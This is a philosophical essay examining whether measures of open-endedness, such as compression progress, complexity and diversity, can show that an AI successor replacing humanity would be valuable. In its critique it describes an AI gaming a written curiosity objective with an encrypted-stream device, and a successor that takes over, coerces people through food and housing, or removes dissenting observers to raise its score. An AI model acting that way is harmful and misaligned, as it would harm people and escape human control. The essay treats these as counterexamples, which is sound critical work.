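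### Interest as progress in compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a curious agent that stores everything it observes, keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that record, rewards itself in proportion to the number of bits each improvement saves, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Newton's law of gravity is an example of such an improvement, because its few symbols shorten the description of a vast number of observations of falling apples and other objects. Einstein's theory saved more bits by explaining observations that had deviated from Newton's predictions.

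Schmidhuber separates interest from beauty. Among comparable things, an observer finds most beautiful the one with the shortest description, given what the observer already knows. Interest is the rate at which the description is getting shorter:

> I(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t)/∂t

where B is the beauty of the data D for the observer at time t, and I is its interest. Suppose a tune takes 1,000 bits to encode at the first hearing, 700 at the second, 600 at the third and 595 at the fourth. The savings are 300, 100 and 5 bits, so by the fourth hearing the tune is at its most beautiful and has almost stopped being interesting. A dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring. The description of the darkness is already as short as it can be, and no one will ever shorten the description of the noise.

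Schmidhuber uses this idea to explain responses to music, faces, art and science, and even why he grinned whenever his juggling improved. You learn nothing more from a song you have just heard ten times, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary, so the best choice is somewhere in between. Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is less obvious, and people who have studied its principles tend to like it more. A face close to the prototype an observer has formed from earlier faces looks beautiful because it takes few extra bits to encode. Artists and scientists both try to create data with regularities that no one had noticed. Scientists can write the regularity down, but someone looking at a painting may feel the improvement without knowing which memories have become simpler.

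Most of this evidence is anecdotal, though Schmidhuber cites experiments in which a related measure, information gain, explained some shifts of human visual attention better than earlier approaches. He also proposes a direct test in which people predict sequences that contain learnable patterns, to see whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest and vanishes when the predictions are perfect. The theory is more convincing about curiosity than about beauty. A blank canvas has a shorter description than any painting, so the theory would rank it as the most beautiful if it didn't limit comparisons to "comparable" things.

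Even if Schmidhuber is right about interest, step 2 is false as stated. Learnability requires only that the observer's error keeps falling, and it can fall by less and less until the observer is learning practically nothing. Step 2 also needs the condition that progress never fades away. It then holds for any observer whose interest works as Schmidhuber describes.

### The encrypted stream

In 2009 Schmidhuber presented the theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, was in the audience. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, *The AI Alignment Problem*, he recalled that Schmidhuber had proposed gains in compression as the one goal an advanced AI would need, since both science and art increase compression. Yudkowsky said he had replied that science does do this, but that a device that "encrypts streams of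 1s and 0s" and then reveals the key would do it far better.

For example, suppose the device writes eight trillion ones (one terabyte) and encrypts them with a random 128-bit key. To an observer without the key, the result looks like noise and takes all eight trillion bits to store. Once the device reveals the key, the observer saves almost the whole terabyte, because the key, a decryption program and the instruction "write eight trillion ones" easily fit into a million bits. This works only if the original stream is regular, since decrypting encrypted noise would only turn one random string into another.

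Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits in all. A theory of everything that compressed this input to almost nothing would save nearly all of those bits. A machine reading a gigabyte a second could save as many in less than eleven hours by compressing 38 of the device's streams, and it would learn only that each stream consists of ones.

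If the device instead reveals each key before sending the stream, the observer can compress the stream as it arrives and so makes no progress by this measure, although it ends up with the same knowledge. The measure also gives the same score to a codebreaker who finds a key by reasoning and to someone who is told it.

The observer wouldn't get bored with the device as it would with a song, because each stream has a new key and so looks like noise until the device reveals that key. Schmidhuber's agent looks for data that it can't compress yet but expects to be able to compress soon, and the device supplies such data. The theory's more recent version has the same problem. *Position*, Schmidhuber and Herrmann's slides for a 2026 conference talk, defines interest as the compression progress one expects from further engagement. Herrmann and Schmidhuber rate an object as most interesting when it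 allows a shorter description of what the observer already holds, as the key does. By their results, recent progress is also the best sign of further progress, so a device that released a key every minute would always look worth studying.

Schmidhuber does not appear to have answered the example in print, but his work suggests some replies. One is that he never meant curiosity to be an agent's only goal. The 2008 paper accepts that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and recommends curiosity because it helps when external rewards are rare. It openly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". An agent with other goals would leave the device alone. This is a good defence of curiosity as a tool, but it gives up step 3, because the agent's discoveries now get their value from its other goals.

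A second possible reply comes from Herrmann and Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that their theory ignores the content of things. They say that knowing about content amounts to having better expectations, for example that a mathematical proof will reward long study and that a noisy string will not. Better expectations help an agent find progress but don't help it decide which progress is worth making, and an agent that understood the device perfectly would be even more certain to use it.

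The most promising reply is to count only regularities that carry over to other data. The law of gravity works for apples and planets, whereas a key is useless beyond its own stream. This excludes Yudkowsky's device, but not one that invents world after world, each with its own arbitrary laws of physics, which the observer could discover and use to predict the rest of that world. Whether endless study of such worlds would be worthwhile is a harder question. Chess is an invented world with arbitrary laws, and many people have spent their lives on it without regret. But two invented worlds could save an observer the same number of bits even if one was as rich as chess and the other was a long list of unrelated rules, so the number of bits saved can't be what makes chess worth playing.

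Yudkowsky concluded from the exchange that people are bad at imagining what would maximise a goal they have written down. Schmidhuber had started with things he admired and noticed that they scored well, without asking what would score highest. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) argues that a powerful AI can be made safe, but not by any simple design, and that it would have to learn human values in detail. One can doubt that remedy and still accept the counterexample. A successor that keeps searching for whatever scores highest would be much more likely to find the device than a human scientist would.

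### Absorbing and harmful things

Ordinary life also has counterexamples to step 3. An influenza virologist finds distant future strains harder to predict than next year's, and each season's data helps predict later strains. So influenza probably satisfies both novelty and learnability for the virologist, at least over a career. The virologist may find influenza fascinating but would still eradicate it if possible.

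Weapons can be just as interesting. At his security hearing in 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, recalled that the 1951 design for the hydrogen bomb was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue about it. Hughes and colleagues mention the dual-use danger that the same discovery may heal or kill, and cite work from 2022 by Fabio Urbina and others. Urbina's team changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules from which a chemist could learn a great deal, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted to be even more toxic.

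A defender of step 3 can say that the virologist values studying influenza, and that the argument needs no other value. Step 3 would then claim only that an observer gains something by engaging with whatever is interesting, even if the world would be better without it. This is much more plausible, because understanding a disease is a real gain for the virologist. But it gives a successor credit only for the engagement, and the measure leaves out the harm to patients.

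The weaker claim has exceptions too. Drivers slow down to stare at an accident, and some people stay up late reading about murders and later wish they hadn't. They are interested in these things but don't value them or the time they spent on them. Step 3 needs at least the assumption that the observer would endorse the interest on reflection.

It also needs an observer to whom things can matter. The formal definition accepts anything that makes predictions, so a program that compresses files can be an observer. A system might stay novel and learnable to such a program for years, yet nothing is valuable to the program. Faggella's other trait, consciousness, is therefore relevant to the argument, since a successor that observed itself without being conscious might fulfil steps 1 and 2 in the technical sense and still gain nothing.

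Even where interest and value go together, interest is only part of what people value. Schmidhuber deliberately leaves out of his account the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the emotional pull of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. LessWrong's *complexity of value* uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake to argue that human values don't reduce to one another. The list includes "adventure and novelty" alongside happiness, knowledge, love, justice and many others.

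### Finding something interesting and its deserving interest

Step 4 moves from what is valuable to an observer to what is valuable without qualification. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepted that counting grass is this man's good. Few people would conclude that his counting makes the universe better, except by making him happy.

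In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill made an argument similar to step 4. He claimed that just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means deserving to be desired, and people desire plenty of things that don't deserve it. "Interesting" can mean either that something holds somebody's attention or that it is worth attention. Slot machines are designed to be interesting to gamblers in the first sense. Steps 2 and 3 use the first sense, but the conclusion needs something like the second.

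Fitting-attitude accounts of value state this difference precisely. Franz Brentano proposed the idea in 1889 and A. C. Ewing developed it in the 1940s. In general form:

> x is valuable if and only if it is fitting to respond to x with a favourable attitude.

An admirable person is one who merits admiration, whether or not anyone admires them. This account seems helpful to someone who wants to define value by an observer's responses, because it explains value in terms of attitudes such as interest. But it depends on which attitudes are fitting. To apply it to a successor, we would have to know whether the successor's artifacts merit interest, and the loss only measures whether they get it. Deciding what merits interest is the judgement that the measure was supposed to replace.

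Interest may also be the wrong attitude to start from, because it can be as fitting towards terrible things as towards wonderful ones. The influenza virus merits a virologist's interest and genocide merits a historian's, but neither is valuable. Admiration and love favour their objects, whereas interest need not. So even if everything a successor produced deserved study, what it produced might be terrible.

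A good reason to take an interest in something does not always make that interest fitting. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a demon who will cause you terrible pain unless you want a saucer of mud. You would then have an excellent reason to want the mud, but it would still be worthless. A successor that controlled people's food and housing could give everyone a good reason to be fascinated by its poetry, even if the poetry were worthless.

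A subjectivist, who thinks that all value is value to somebody, would reject the distinction between finding and deserving. On this view, "valuable, full stop" can only mean valuable to some observers once we have taken all of them into account. This is the best defence of step 4, and it fits Samuel's reply to the torch argument. But it needs a way to combine what is valuable to different observers, and step 4 doesn't supply one. If we simply add up the value to each observer, a successor could improve its score by removing the people who disliked what it made. After a complete takeover it might be the only observer left, and everything that interested it would count as valuable.

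Some people accept that result. In *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines someone who is content with a galaxy of agents nothing like us who "find great value and interest in their own goals". Yudkowsky says he doesn't object to strangeness itself, but he holds that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. That claim needs defending as much as step 4 does. Yudkowsky and the imagined speaker could agree on how novel and learnable the galaxy was, and they would still disagree about its worth.

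### An idealised observer

One might repair the argument by choosing a better observer. A fully informed and impartial observer would presumably not find the slot machine or the saucer of mud interesting, and "merits interest" might mean "would interest the ideal observer". Roderick Firth gave the classic version of this idea for ethics in 1952. His ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can imagine them vividly, is impartial and calm, and is otherwise a normal person.

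Firth's observer can't measure open-endedness, because nothing is novel to someone who knows all the facts, as with the alien who knew everything about aircraft. A limited observer could be the one surprised, and an ideal observer could judge whether the surprises are worth having. But the ideal observer would then make every judgement of value, and the measure would only show how long the surprises keep coming.

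Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasons perfectly from limited data, so it can be surprised, but it has no preferences. If a successor invents a plague and a vaccine, two ideal predictors with the same data will agree about how surprising each invention was, even if one predictor belongs to an agent that wants the plague to spread. An agent can predict perfectly and still have bad aims, which is why people who worry about advanced AI don't expect intelligence alone to make it benevolent.

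A third option is to idealise human beings. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes, roughly, that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Idealised humans could still be curious, and we have more reason to trust their judgements than those of a bare predictor. But their judgements could settle what is valuable only if they roughly agreed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether, in reasonably good conditions, agreement among people with power would be widespread, whether it would be accurate, and whether it would motivate them to act. It points out that if all three held, even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. By the same reasoning, it would hardly matter which successor took over, as long as it had time to think and its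 mind responded to reflection as a human mind does.

Humans and machines are even less likely to agree. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think that general intelligences might one day share a sense of what is interesting, but they stress that humans and present AI systems learn differently and know different things, so the same thing may teach one something and the other nothing. An ideal human and an ideal successor might therefore both judge flawlessly by their own standards and still find different things interesting.

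We also have to choose which conditions make an observer ideal. A well-informed, vividly imaginative sadist might be more interested in torture than an ignorant one. Firth's requirement that the observer be otherwise normal excludes the sadist only because sadism is rare. Requiring kindness would also exclude sadists, but it would assume the value that the repair was meant to establish.

### The argument with its missing premises

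The argument can go through if somebody adds what each step leaves out:

1. For some observer, the successor keeps producing artifacts that are novel and learnable, and the observer's learning does not fade away.
2. That observer's interest follows learning.
3. Things can be good or bad for the observer, who would endorse the interest on reflection and is learning about something worth understanding.
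4. The observer's good counts from an impartial standpoint, and the artifacts do no harm that outweighs it.
5. So the successor keeps producing value on balance.

If the observers are human, the second premise is roughly true and the third is often true. A mathematician who follows a successor's theorems probably gains something worth having, and the theorems may hurt nobody. But the first premise fails once people can no longer follow the work. If the successor is its own observer, the first premise could hold for much longer, but the second and third depend on what its mind is like, which we can't learn from a record of its artifacts alone. The fourth premise is a moral claim whoever the observer is.

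## Whether complexity and variety are good in themselves

The argument through interest depends on there being an observer of the right kind. A defender of the measures could instead hold that what the measures count is good whether or not anyone finds it interesting. On this view, a galaxy full of intricate, lasting and varied things is better than a galaxy of gravel, even if nobody ever visits either. Several philosophers have defended something close to this, though they disagree about which property makes things good.

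### Two worlds that nobody sees

G. E. Moore tests whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. This excludes usefulness, because there is nothing else for the thing to be useful for. In the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore applies the test to two worlds. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, trees, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. The other is a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better that the beautiful world exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if nothing better were possible.

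Moore was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who had written in *The Methods of Ethics* that no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that nobody could ever contemplate. Sidgwick thought that when people call beauty objective, they mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists independently of any mind. He held that beauty and knowledge matter only through the happiness of sentient beings, because on calm reflection he could find no other justification for caring about them, and because common opinion seemed to honour them roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He admitted that some cultivated people disagree, and that people respect research with no known use, but he attributed this respect to experience, since seemingly useless knowledge has often proved useful later.

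Moore's example may not separate the value of beauty from the value of someone seeing it. He puts sunsets in the beautiful world, but a sunset is a view from a particular place on the ground, so anyone who imagines one has already supplied a spectator. If someone described the two worlds only by listing where every particle is, most people's preference for the beautiful one would probably weaken. Moore could reply that we also have to imagine a stranger's pain to judge it, and that the pain would be bad even if we didn't imagine it. That is true, but the stranger feels the pain, whereas nobody experiences the unseen mountains.

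Even if Moore is right, unseen beauty has little value. In *The Ideal*, the book's last chapter, he concedes that its value is "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. He thinks the greatest goods by far are affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things. So even Moore, the philosopher most willing to value such an outcome, would see very little value in a successor filling the galaxy with beautiful objects but no minds.

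The measures don't track the beauty Moore valued either. The assembly formula averages over all the objects in a collection, so the rock and water in his beautiful world would dilute the complicated molecules in its trees. His heap of filth is chemically rich and would probably score higher.

### Nozick's organic unity

Robert Nozick's proposal in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) looks more promising, because it names a structural property. He holds that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, or how far it binds diverse parts into a whole. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2021) explains that he starts from rankings he thinks people already make. They prefer paintings that unify varied forms, colours and themes to monotonous ones. They prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's because it explains more kinds of data, and they value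 humans above worms, which are less diverse and less complex. Nozick argues that organic unity best explains all these rankings. He doesn't claim that organic unity is the only value, so pleasure could be a separate good.

The Advocates' *When Darkness Fell on Consentia*, an essay on political communities, reproduces the passage in which Nozick comes nearest to a formula for organic unity. If D is the diversity of the material and U is how unified it is, organic unity rises with D when U stays fixed and with U when D stays fixed. Suppose one object has D = 9 and U = 2, and another has D = 4 and U = 4. If organic unity is D × U, the first object has more, 18 to 16. If it is D × U², the second has more, 64 to 36. Both formulas meet Nozick's conditions, and he gives no way to choose between them. He also thinks that what counts as unifying differs from one domain to another.

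For scientific theories, Schmidhuber's compression progress might come close to what Nozick meant, since Newton's theory rates highly on both. The assembly index mostly conflicts with Nozick's idea, as with the fugue, whose recurring theme lowered its score.

Two short tunes show how far apart the ideas are. Ignoring the lengths of the notes, "Frère Jacques" begins

> C D E C, C D E C, E F G, E F G.

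With single notes as the basic parts, its assembly index is 8. Building C D E C takes three joins and doubling it takes one more. E F G takes two joins and doubling it one, and a last join connects the halves. No route is shorter, because each join puts one pair of notes side by side for the first time, and the tune contains eight different neighbouring pairs. Now replace every D with F♯, every E with B, every F with E♭ and every G with A:

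> C F♯ B C, C F♯ B C, B E♭ A, B E♭ A.

The pattern of repeats is the same, so the index is again 8. If a library keeps 100 copies of each for a century, the two sets of copies have the same assembly, about 2,950, and the same count of years survived. Each tune also uses five different notes. But the first climbs by small steps within one key, and its second phrase continues the climb from the first phrase's peak. The second tune jumps abruptly from note to note. With equal diversity and less unity, it ranks lower for Nozick. The measures can't distinguish the tunes because they depend only on which notes are the same, while unity depends on how different notes are related. Using the intervals between notes as the basic parts might separate this pair, but substituting intervals in the same way would produce another pair that the measures can't distinguish.

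The evidence for Nozick's theory is also thin. John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that Nozick did not systematically survey how people rank things or engage with contrary views. Danaher finds the theory plausible for scientific theories and doubtful for art. He also rejects using organic unity to rank human lives, although people presumably differ in how well they unify diverse elements. A successionist could argue that if humans outrank worms because they integrate more, a successor that integrated more than humans would outrank humans. Anyone who refuses to rank people by organic unity needs a reason to use it to rank people against machines.

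### Information and its destruction

Luciano Floridi's information ethics, which he developed from the late 1990s, requires much less than beauty or unity for a thing to matter morally. It treats everything that exists as an informational object with a minimal moral claim simply because it exists. Floridi holds that being is more fundamental than life, and that entropy is more fundamental than pain. By entropy he means the destruction or corruption of things, which he expressly distinguishes from entropy in physics. *Metaphysical Foundations for Information Ethics* explains that the theory starts from the harm things suffer rather than the character of those who act, and that it covers plants, lifeless artifacts and even intellectual property.

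According to Brey (2008), this theory gives people four duties: not to cause entropy, to prevent it, to remove it, and to promote the flourishing of informational things and of the infosphere, the whole environment they make up. The last duty includes helping the infosphere grow continuously, which is close to the successor criterion.

The formal measures would not capture Floridi's main point. Suppose one of a library's 1,000 volumes is a manuscript that exists nowhere else. The manuscript adds nothing to the library's assembly because it has no duplicate. If someone burns it, the formula divides by 999 instead of 1,000, so the library's assembly rises by about 0.1 per cent. Floridi would clearly call the burning evil. A count of distinct components would fall, but it would fall just as much if a junk email were lost. Floridi doesn't need a finer measure here, because a pebble has the same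 minimal claim as a cathedral, and other considerations can override that claim.

Himma, in *There's something about Mary*, concludes that Floridi's arguments are insufficient and that his view is implausible by ordinary intuitions. Capurro, in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, objects to treating value as a basic category of being. Himma's point about intuitions is hard to answer, because few people feel that they owe even a little respect to a corrupted file. The loss to readers can explain why burning a manuscript is wrong, and the absence of such a loss explains why we are indifferent to the file.

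### Value as a long computation

Vidal and Delahaye's 2019 chapter *Universal Ethics* is the closest precedent for using a formal complexity measure as a measure of value. They want an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including machines and extraterrestrials. They observe that we value living beings, books, artworks and theories, and want to keep and multiply them. In their view, such things get their value from the long computation needed to produce them, which they call organised complexity, rather than from the number of bits they contain.

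Their first approximation is Charles Bennett's logical depth, roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. This handles two cases that other measures get wrong. A row of a million A's is shallow because its shortest program finishes quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program just prints it, and copying the string doesn't make it deep.

But a long computation can also produce something deep and worthless. For example, a short program could scramble a number with a fixed rule, scramble the result, and continue for a thousand trillion steps, writing down every billionth value. The output would be a list of a million numbers that looks like noise. As far as anyone knows, if the scrambling rule is good, no short program can produce the list quickly. The list is therefore very deep, but nobody would want to keep, multiply or share it.

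### Complex things that are not better

A tax code that has accumulated exceptions for a century is more complex than the original and usually worse. This is an objection to using the assembly index, or any plain count of parts, as a measure of value. It is not an objection to Nozick's view, because he can say that the exceptions add diversity but destroy unity.

Parasites are a harder case for Nozick's theory that organic unity is valuable. The lancet liver fluke starts in a snail that has eaten its eggs. Ants eat the larvae in the slime the snail sheds, and one larva settles near the ant's brain and makes the ant climb a blade of grass in the evening and clamp its jaws there. A grazing sheep swallows the ant, and the adult flukes live in the sheep's liver. This life cycle has a lot of organic unity because it connects three very different hosts, yet a farmer who could remove the fluke from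 the world would do so without regret. Nozick could answer that the fluke has real value which the harm to the sheep outweighs. This saves the theory, but it means that measuring the organic unity of a successor's creations can't show whether they are good on balance.

The same difficulty arises when the complex things are minds. Moore thought that a universe containing only minds that delight in cruelty would be far worse than no universe at all, and that more delight in the cruelty would make it worse. Making those minds more complex would hardly make such a universe good.

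Simple pleasures also count against complexity as the source of value. A dog enjoying a scratch behind the ears seems to matter more than a clock the size of a city that nobody will ever consult. A defender could correctly reply that the dog's brain is far more complex than the clock. But the brain is about as complex when the dog is in pain, and that state is much worse, so the amount of complexity can't explain the difference between the two states. A theory that counts pleasure as a separate good can accept this, but applying it requires knowing what a successor feels, which a purely structural measure was meant to make unnecessary.

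### Another copy or a different life

Variety differs from complexity, because a world can contain many kinds of simple thing or a single intricate kind repeated. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, trace the idea that variety is good in itself to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that even though an angel is better than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. Baum and Owe define diversity as increasing with the number of categories, how evenly things are spread among them, and how much the categories differ. They adapt Moore's test by imagining a capsule that survives the destruction of the universe, and conclude that many kinds of diversity have some intrinsic value, though it may be weak compared with other values.

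The question becomes pressing if technology can copy minds. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill, who is developing the view with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds with equal populations. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, hardly any two of them alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply the opposite. By the first, raising everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off person is an improvement, because some people gain and nobody loses. By the second, only the number of lives at each level matters, so the resulting world is exactly as good as Homogeneity. On these principles, Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

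Many people accept that conclusion. Each copy feels its own joy, which is no weaker because someone elsewhere feels the same. Elliott Thornley notes that turning Homogeneity into Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits no one. Others argue that variety seems good in itself only because it is useful. It helps a society explore and learn, and a mixed future is a sensible hedge when we are unsure what is valuable. *The Reified Referent*, a critique of the view, adds that people who care most about reducing suffering may find it dangerous to value variety, because pursuing variety can widen the range of experience toward both joy and suffering.

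MacAskill's main argument for variety starts from a single life. Offered an immensely long life, most people would choose many wonderful experiences over the best one repeated forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. If the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance, as utilitarians tend to think, the same preference should hold across lives. Someone who thinks the boundaries do matter can accept the preference within a life but reject it across lives, because a person enjoys the variety in their own life but no one lives all the lives in a varied world. In replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill answers Thornley that this objection would equally rule out any value in art or nature beyond its benefit to someone, which is a problem only for people who believe in such value. He also grants that the view won't persuade people who don't share the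 starting intuition.

The Saturation View says that similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate, and that their total value approaches a limit. Suppose a type of experience with total wellbeing x contributes 1,000x/(x + 1,000) to the value of the world. If each happy copy has a wellbeing of 1, one copy contributes 0.999 and two contribute 1.996. A million copies contribute only 999, while half a million each of two very different types contribute about 1,996 in total. On this view, another copy of a good life adds nearly as much as a different life while copies are few, and almost nothing once they are very common.

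| | Effect of adding a second identical life | Variety against Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up wellbeing | Adds as much as the first | Homogeneity better |
| Saturation View | Adds almost as much as the first | Variety better, if the worlds are large |
| Diversity in the activity statistics | Adds nothing | Variety far higher |
| Assembly | Raises the score from zero | Homogeneity far higher |

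Neither formal measure matches either moral answer. Assembly is zero for a world of a billion unique lives, and the diversity count is one for a world of a billion identical lives.

MacAskill notes that, on the Saturation View, a future of varied and joyful human-like lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it left out alien or artificial kinds of mind. This is a reason to want AI minds to exist, but it is equally a reason against letting them replace us. A successor that ended human life would leave the human part of the range of possible minds empty, and it would do worse still if it found the most efficient kind of happy mind and copied only that.

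Applying the view to a real successor would require a map of how similar experiences are to one another. MacAskill suggests that this map can be based on moral judgement, so that it counts only variety worth having. Two people who disagreed about whether a machine's delight in a proof is the same kind of experience as a mathematician's would draw different maps and calculate different total values for the same future.

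## Open-endedness as a necessary or sufficient condition

Theories that value variety usually treat it as one good among several. The successor criterion instead uses expansion to decide whether a takeover is acceptable. If open-endedness is a sufficient condition, any successor that has it is acceptable, whatever else is true of it. If it is a necessary condition, no successor without it is acceptable. A single convincing counterexample refutes either claim.

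### Three successors and their scores

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a technologically advanced society in which some structures are more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no being is conscious or has a welfare that matters. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. To make the case measurable, suppose that automated firms run this society and sell one another engines, chips and proofs. Each year they introduce new designs equal to 2 per cent of those in use and withdraw the worst-performing 1 per cent. They keep a thousand copies of every physical design.

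The cruel civilisation invents and discards at the same rates, but its inhabitants are conscious. A tenth of them own everything and keep the rest in pain, partly to extract work from them and partly for amusement.

The finished civilisation consists of ten billion conscious machines that each live for a thousand years. They are happy, wise and fair to one another. Their library holds ten million books, games, proofs and pieces of music, which they perform, teach and argue about, but nobody has added to it for 10,000 years.

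| Measure | Empty society | Cruel civilisation | Finished civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and learnability | Passes | Passes | Fails for an observer who knows the library |
| Bit-equivalent | Grows steadily | Grows steadily | Constant |
| Evolutionary activity | Top class | Top class | Nothing new succeeds |
| Assembly | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Functional information | High and rising | High and rising | High and constant |

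Suppose the observer is a program that forecasts designs, and its expected error for generation T, after studying the first t generations, is T/t. After ten generations, the error is 5 for the fiftieth and 6 for the sixtieth, so later designs are harder to predict, as novelty requires. After twenty generations, the error for the fiftieth falls to 2.5, so more history improves the forecast, as learnability requires. The bit-equivalent grows if higher output keeps requiring more knowledge of the world, as it does in the insatiable linear bandit if we read its features as industrial processes.

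The stock of designs grows by 1 per cent a year, or about 21,000-fold in a thousand years, and a steady share of it is new. Good designs last longer than those in a neutral shadow, where withdrawals are random, because the firms withdraw the worst designs. A warehouse that holds only copies of one device with an assembly index of 40 scores about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. These calculations would be the same whether anyone was enjoying the devices or suffering.

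Assembly and functional information describe a collection at one moment, so they can't show that the finished civilisation stopped inventing. Its failure on the first measure also depends on what the observer predicts. An observer who predicts weekly attendance at its concerts will find both novelty and learnability if attendance drifts around an average.

### A society with nobody in it

A society without consciousness could arise without anyone planning it. Slate Star Codex Abridged, which condenses Scott Alexander's writing, points out that much of what people like, such as love, art and hobbies, is not the most productive use of resources, and that Bostrom worries the same may be true of consciousness. If consciousness takes computing power and adds nothing to output, firms that remove it from their digital workers will undercut firms that don't, and competition will eventually eliminate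 it. A successor could therefore have conscious members at the handover and lose them later without any drop in its open-endedness scores.

In Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a related case, an agent that has every human value except the valuing of experience and goes on making real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He admits he doesn't know whether this is possible, but thinks a universe without witnesses might as well not exist. Moore would allow the empty society the slight value of unseen beauty. Neither view makes that society a good replacement for humanity.

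The usual reply is that minds rich enough to produce all this would be conscious. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, so a machine that did all the jobs of a human mind would have our experiences too. *Why is anything conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024, revised March 2026) offers some support with a formal theory of how living bodies organise themselves to interpret raw sensation by valence, meaning how good or bad it is for them. If interpretation depends on feeling in this way, intelligence without feeling would be odd, at least in organisms.

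The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues instead, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), that consciousness depends on being a living organism, and he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for it. He considers artificial consciousness unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, a successor that runs on ordinary computers would probably be a society with no conscious members, however intelligent it was.

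Even if functionalism is true, open-endedness doesn't imply a rich mind. Evolution, the standard example of open-endedness, worked only on microbes for more than two billion years. Unless microbes are conscious, it produced no conscious beings for most of its history. Bostrom's society might likewise contain no single rich mind, only specialised programs that trade with one another. A functionalist could answer that the society as a whole is conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. But this answer requires a much stranger claim than that clever machines have feelings.

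In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett suspects that people doubt the moral worth of AIs with non-human goals because they picture a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. He has a point, since strange goals are no evidence that an AI lacks experience. This supports the case for AI successors in general, but it gives no reason to infer consciousness from a record of inventions.

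One can also deny that a successor needs consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça require humanity's heirs to be at least sentient or rational, so a rational machine without feelings would qualify. They suggest that even unconscious heirs could keep human knowledge and skills as a gift for visitors from other planets, though that value would depend on visitors arriving. In a 2024 commentary on their paper, Erler notes that philosophers dispute whether "zombies", beings that act exactly as we do without experiencing anything, are possible. If they aren't, an exact functional copy of a human would be conscious, but this wouldn't show that a society of automated firms is conscious, because it isn't such a copy.

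### Invention in the service of cruelty

The cruel civilisation has plenty of consciousness, so the replies about rich minds don't apply. It also shows why inspecting the inventions one by one would not be enough. Suppose it has a kind twin with the same inventions and the same number of copies of each, including an anaesthetic. The kind twin gives the anaesthetic to anyone who needs an operation, while the cruel civilisation's owners take it for headaches and operate on their captives without it. A judge who went only by the catalogue of inventions and approved every item would have to approve both civilisations, because the catalogue doesn't record who gets the anaesthetic.

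A defender might reply that such a place could not stay inventive, because discovery needs free argument and frightened people hide their mistakes. This shows at most that open-endedness is some evidence of decency, because people can also invent under coercion. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, for example, developed the Tu-2 bomber while held in a prison design bureau. An AI civilisation could also give its inventors complete freedom and torment only those whose ideas it didn't need.

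A bolder reply is that the achievements outweigh the cruelty. Anyone who says this has to explain why the kind twin, which has identical achievements, is not the only acceptable one. Once they admit that the kind twin is better, they are using a standard other than expansion.

### A civilisation that has stopped inventing

The finished civilisation is a test of whether open-endedness is necessary for value. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks the related question of what life would be like in a "solved world", where superintelligence has gone well and nobody's effort is needed for anything. The book's epigraph is a question about what a greyhound would do if it caught the mechanical lure.

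Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument that a civilisation like this lacks something. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. He thinks this omission would make the future nearly worthless. He also doesn't expect every intelligent mind to have boredom, because most possible optimisers would explore for as long as exploring paid off and then keep using the best option they had found.

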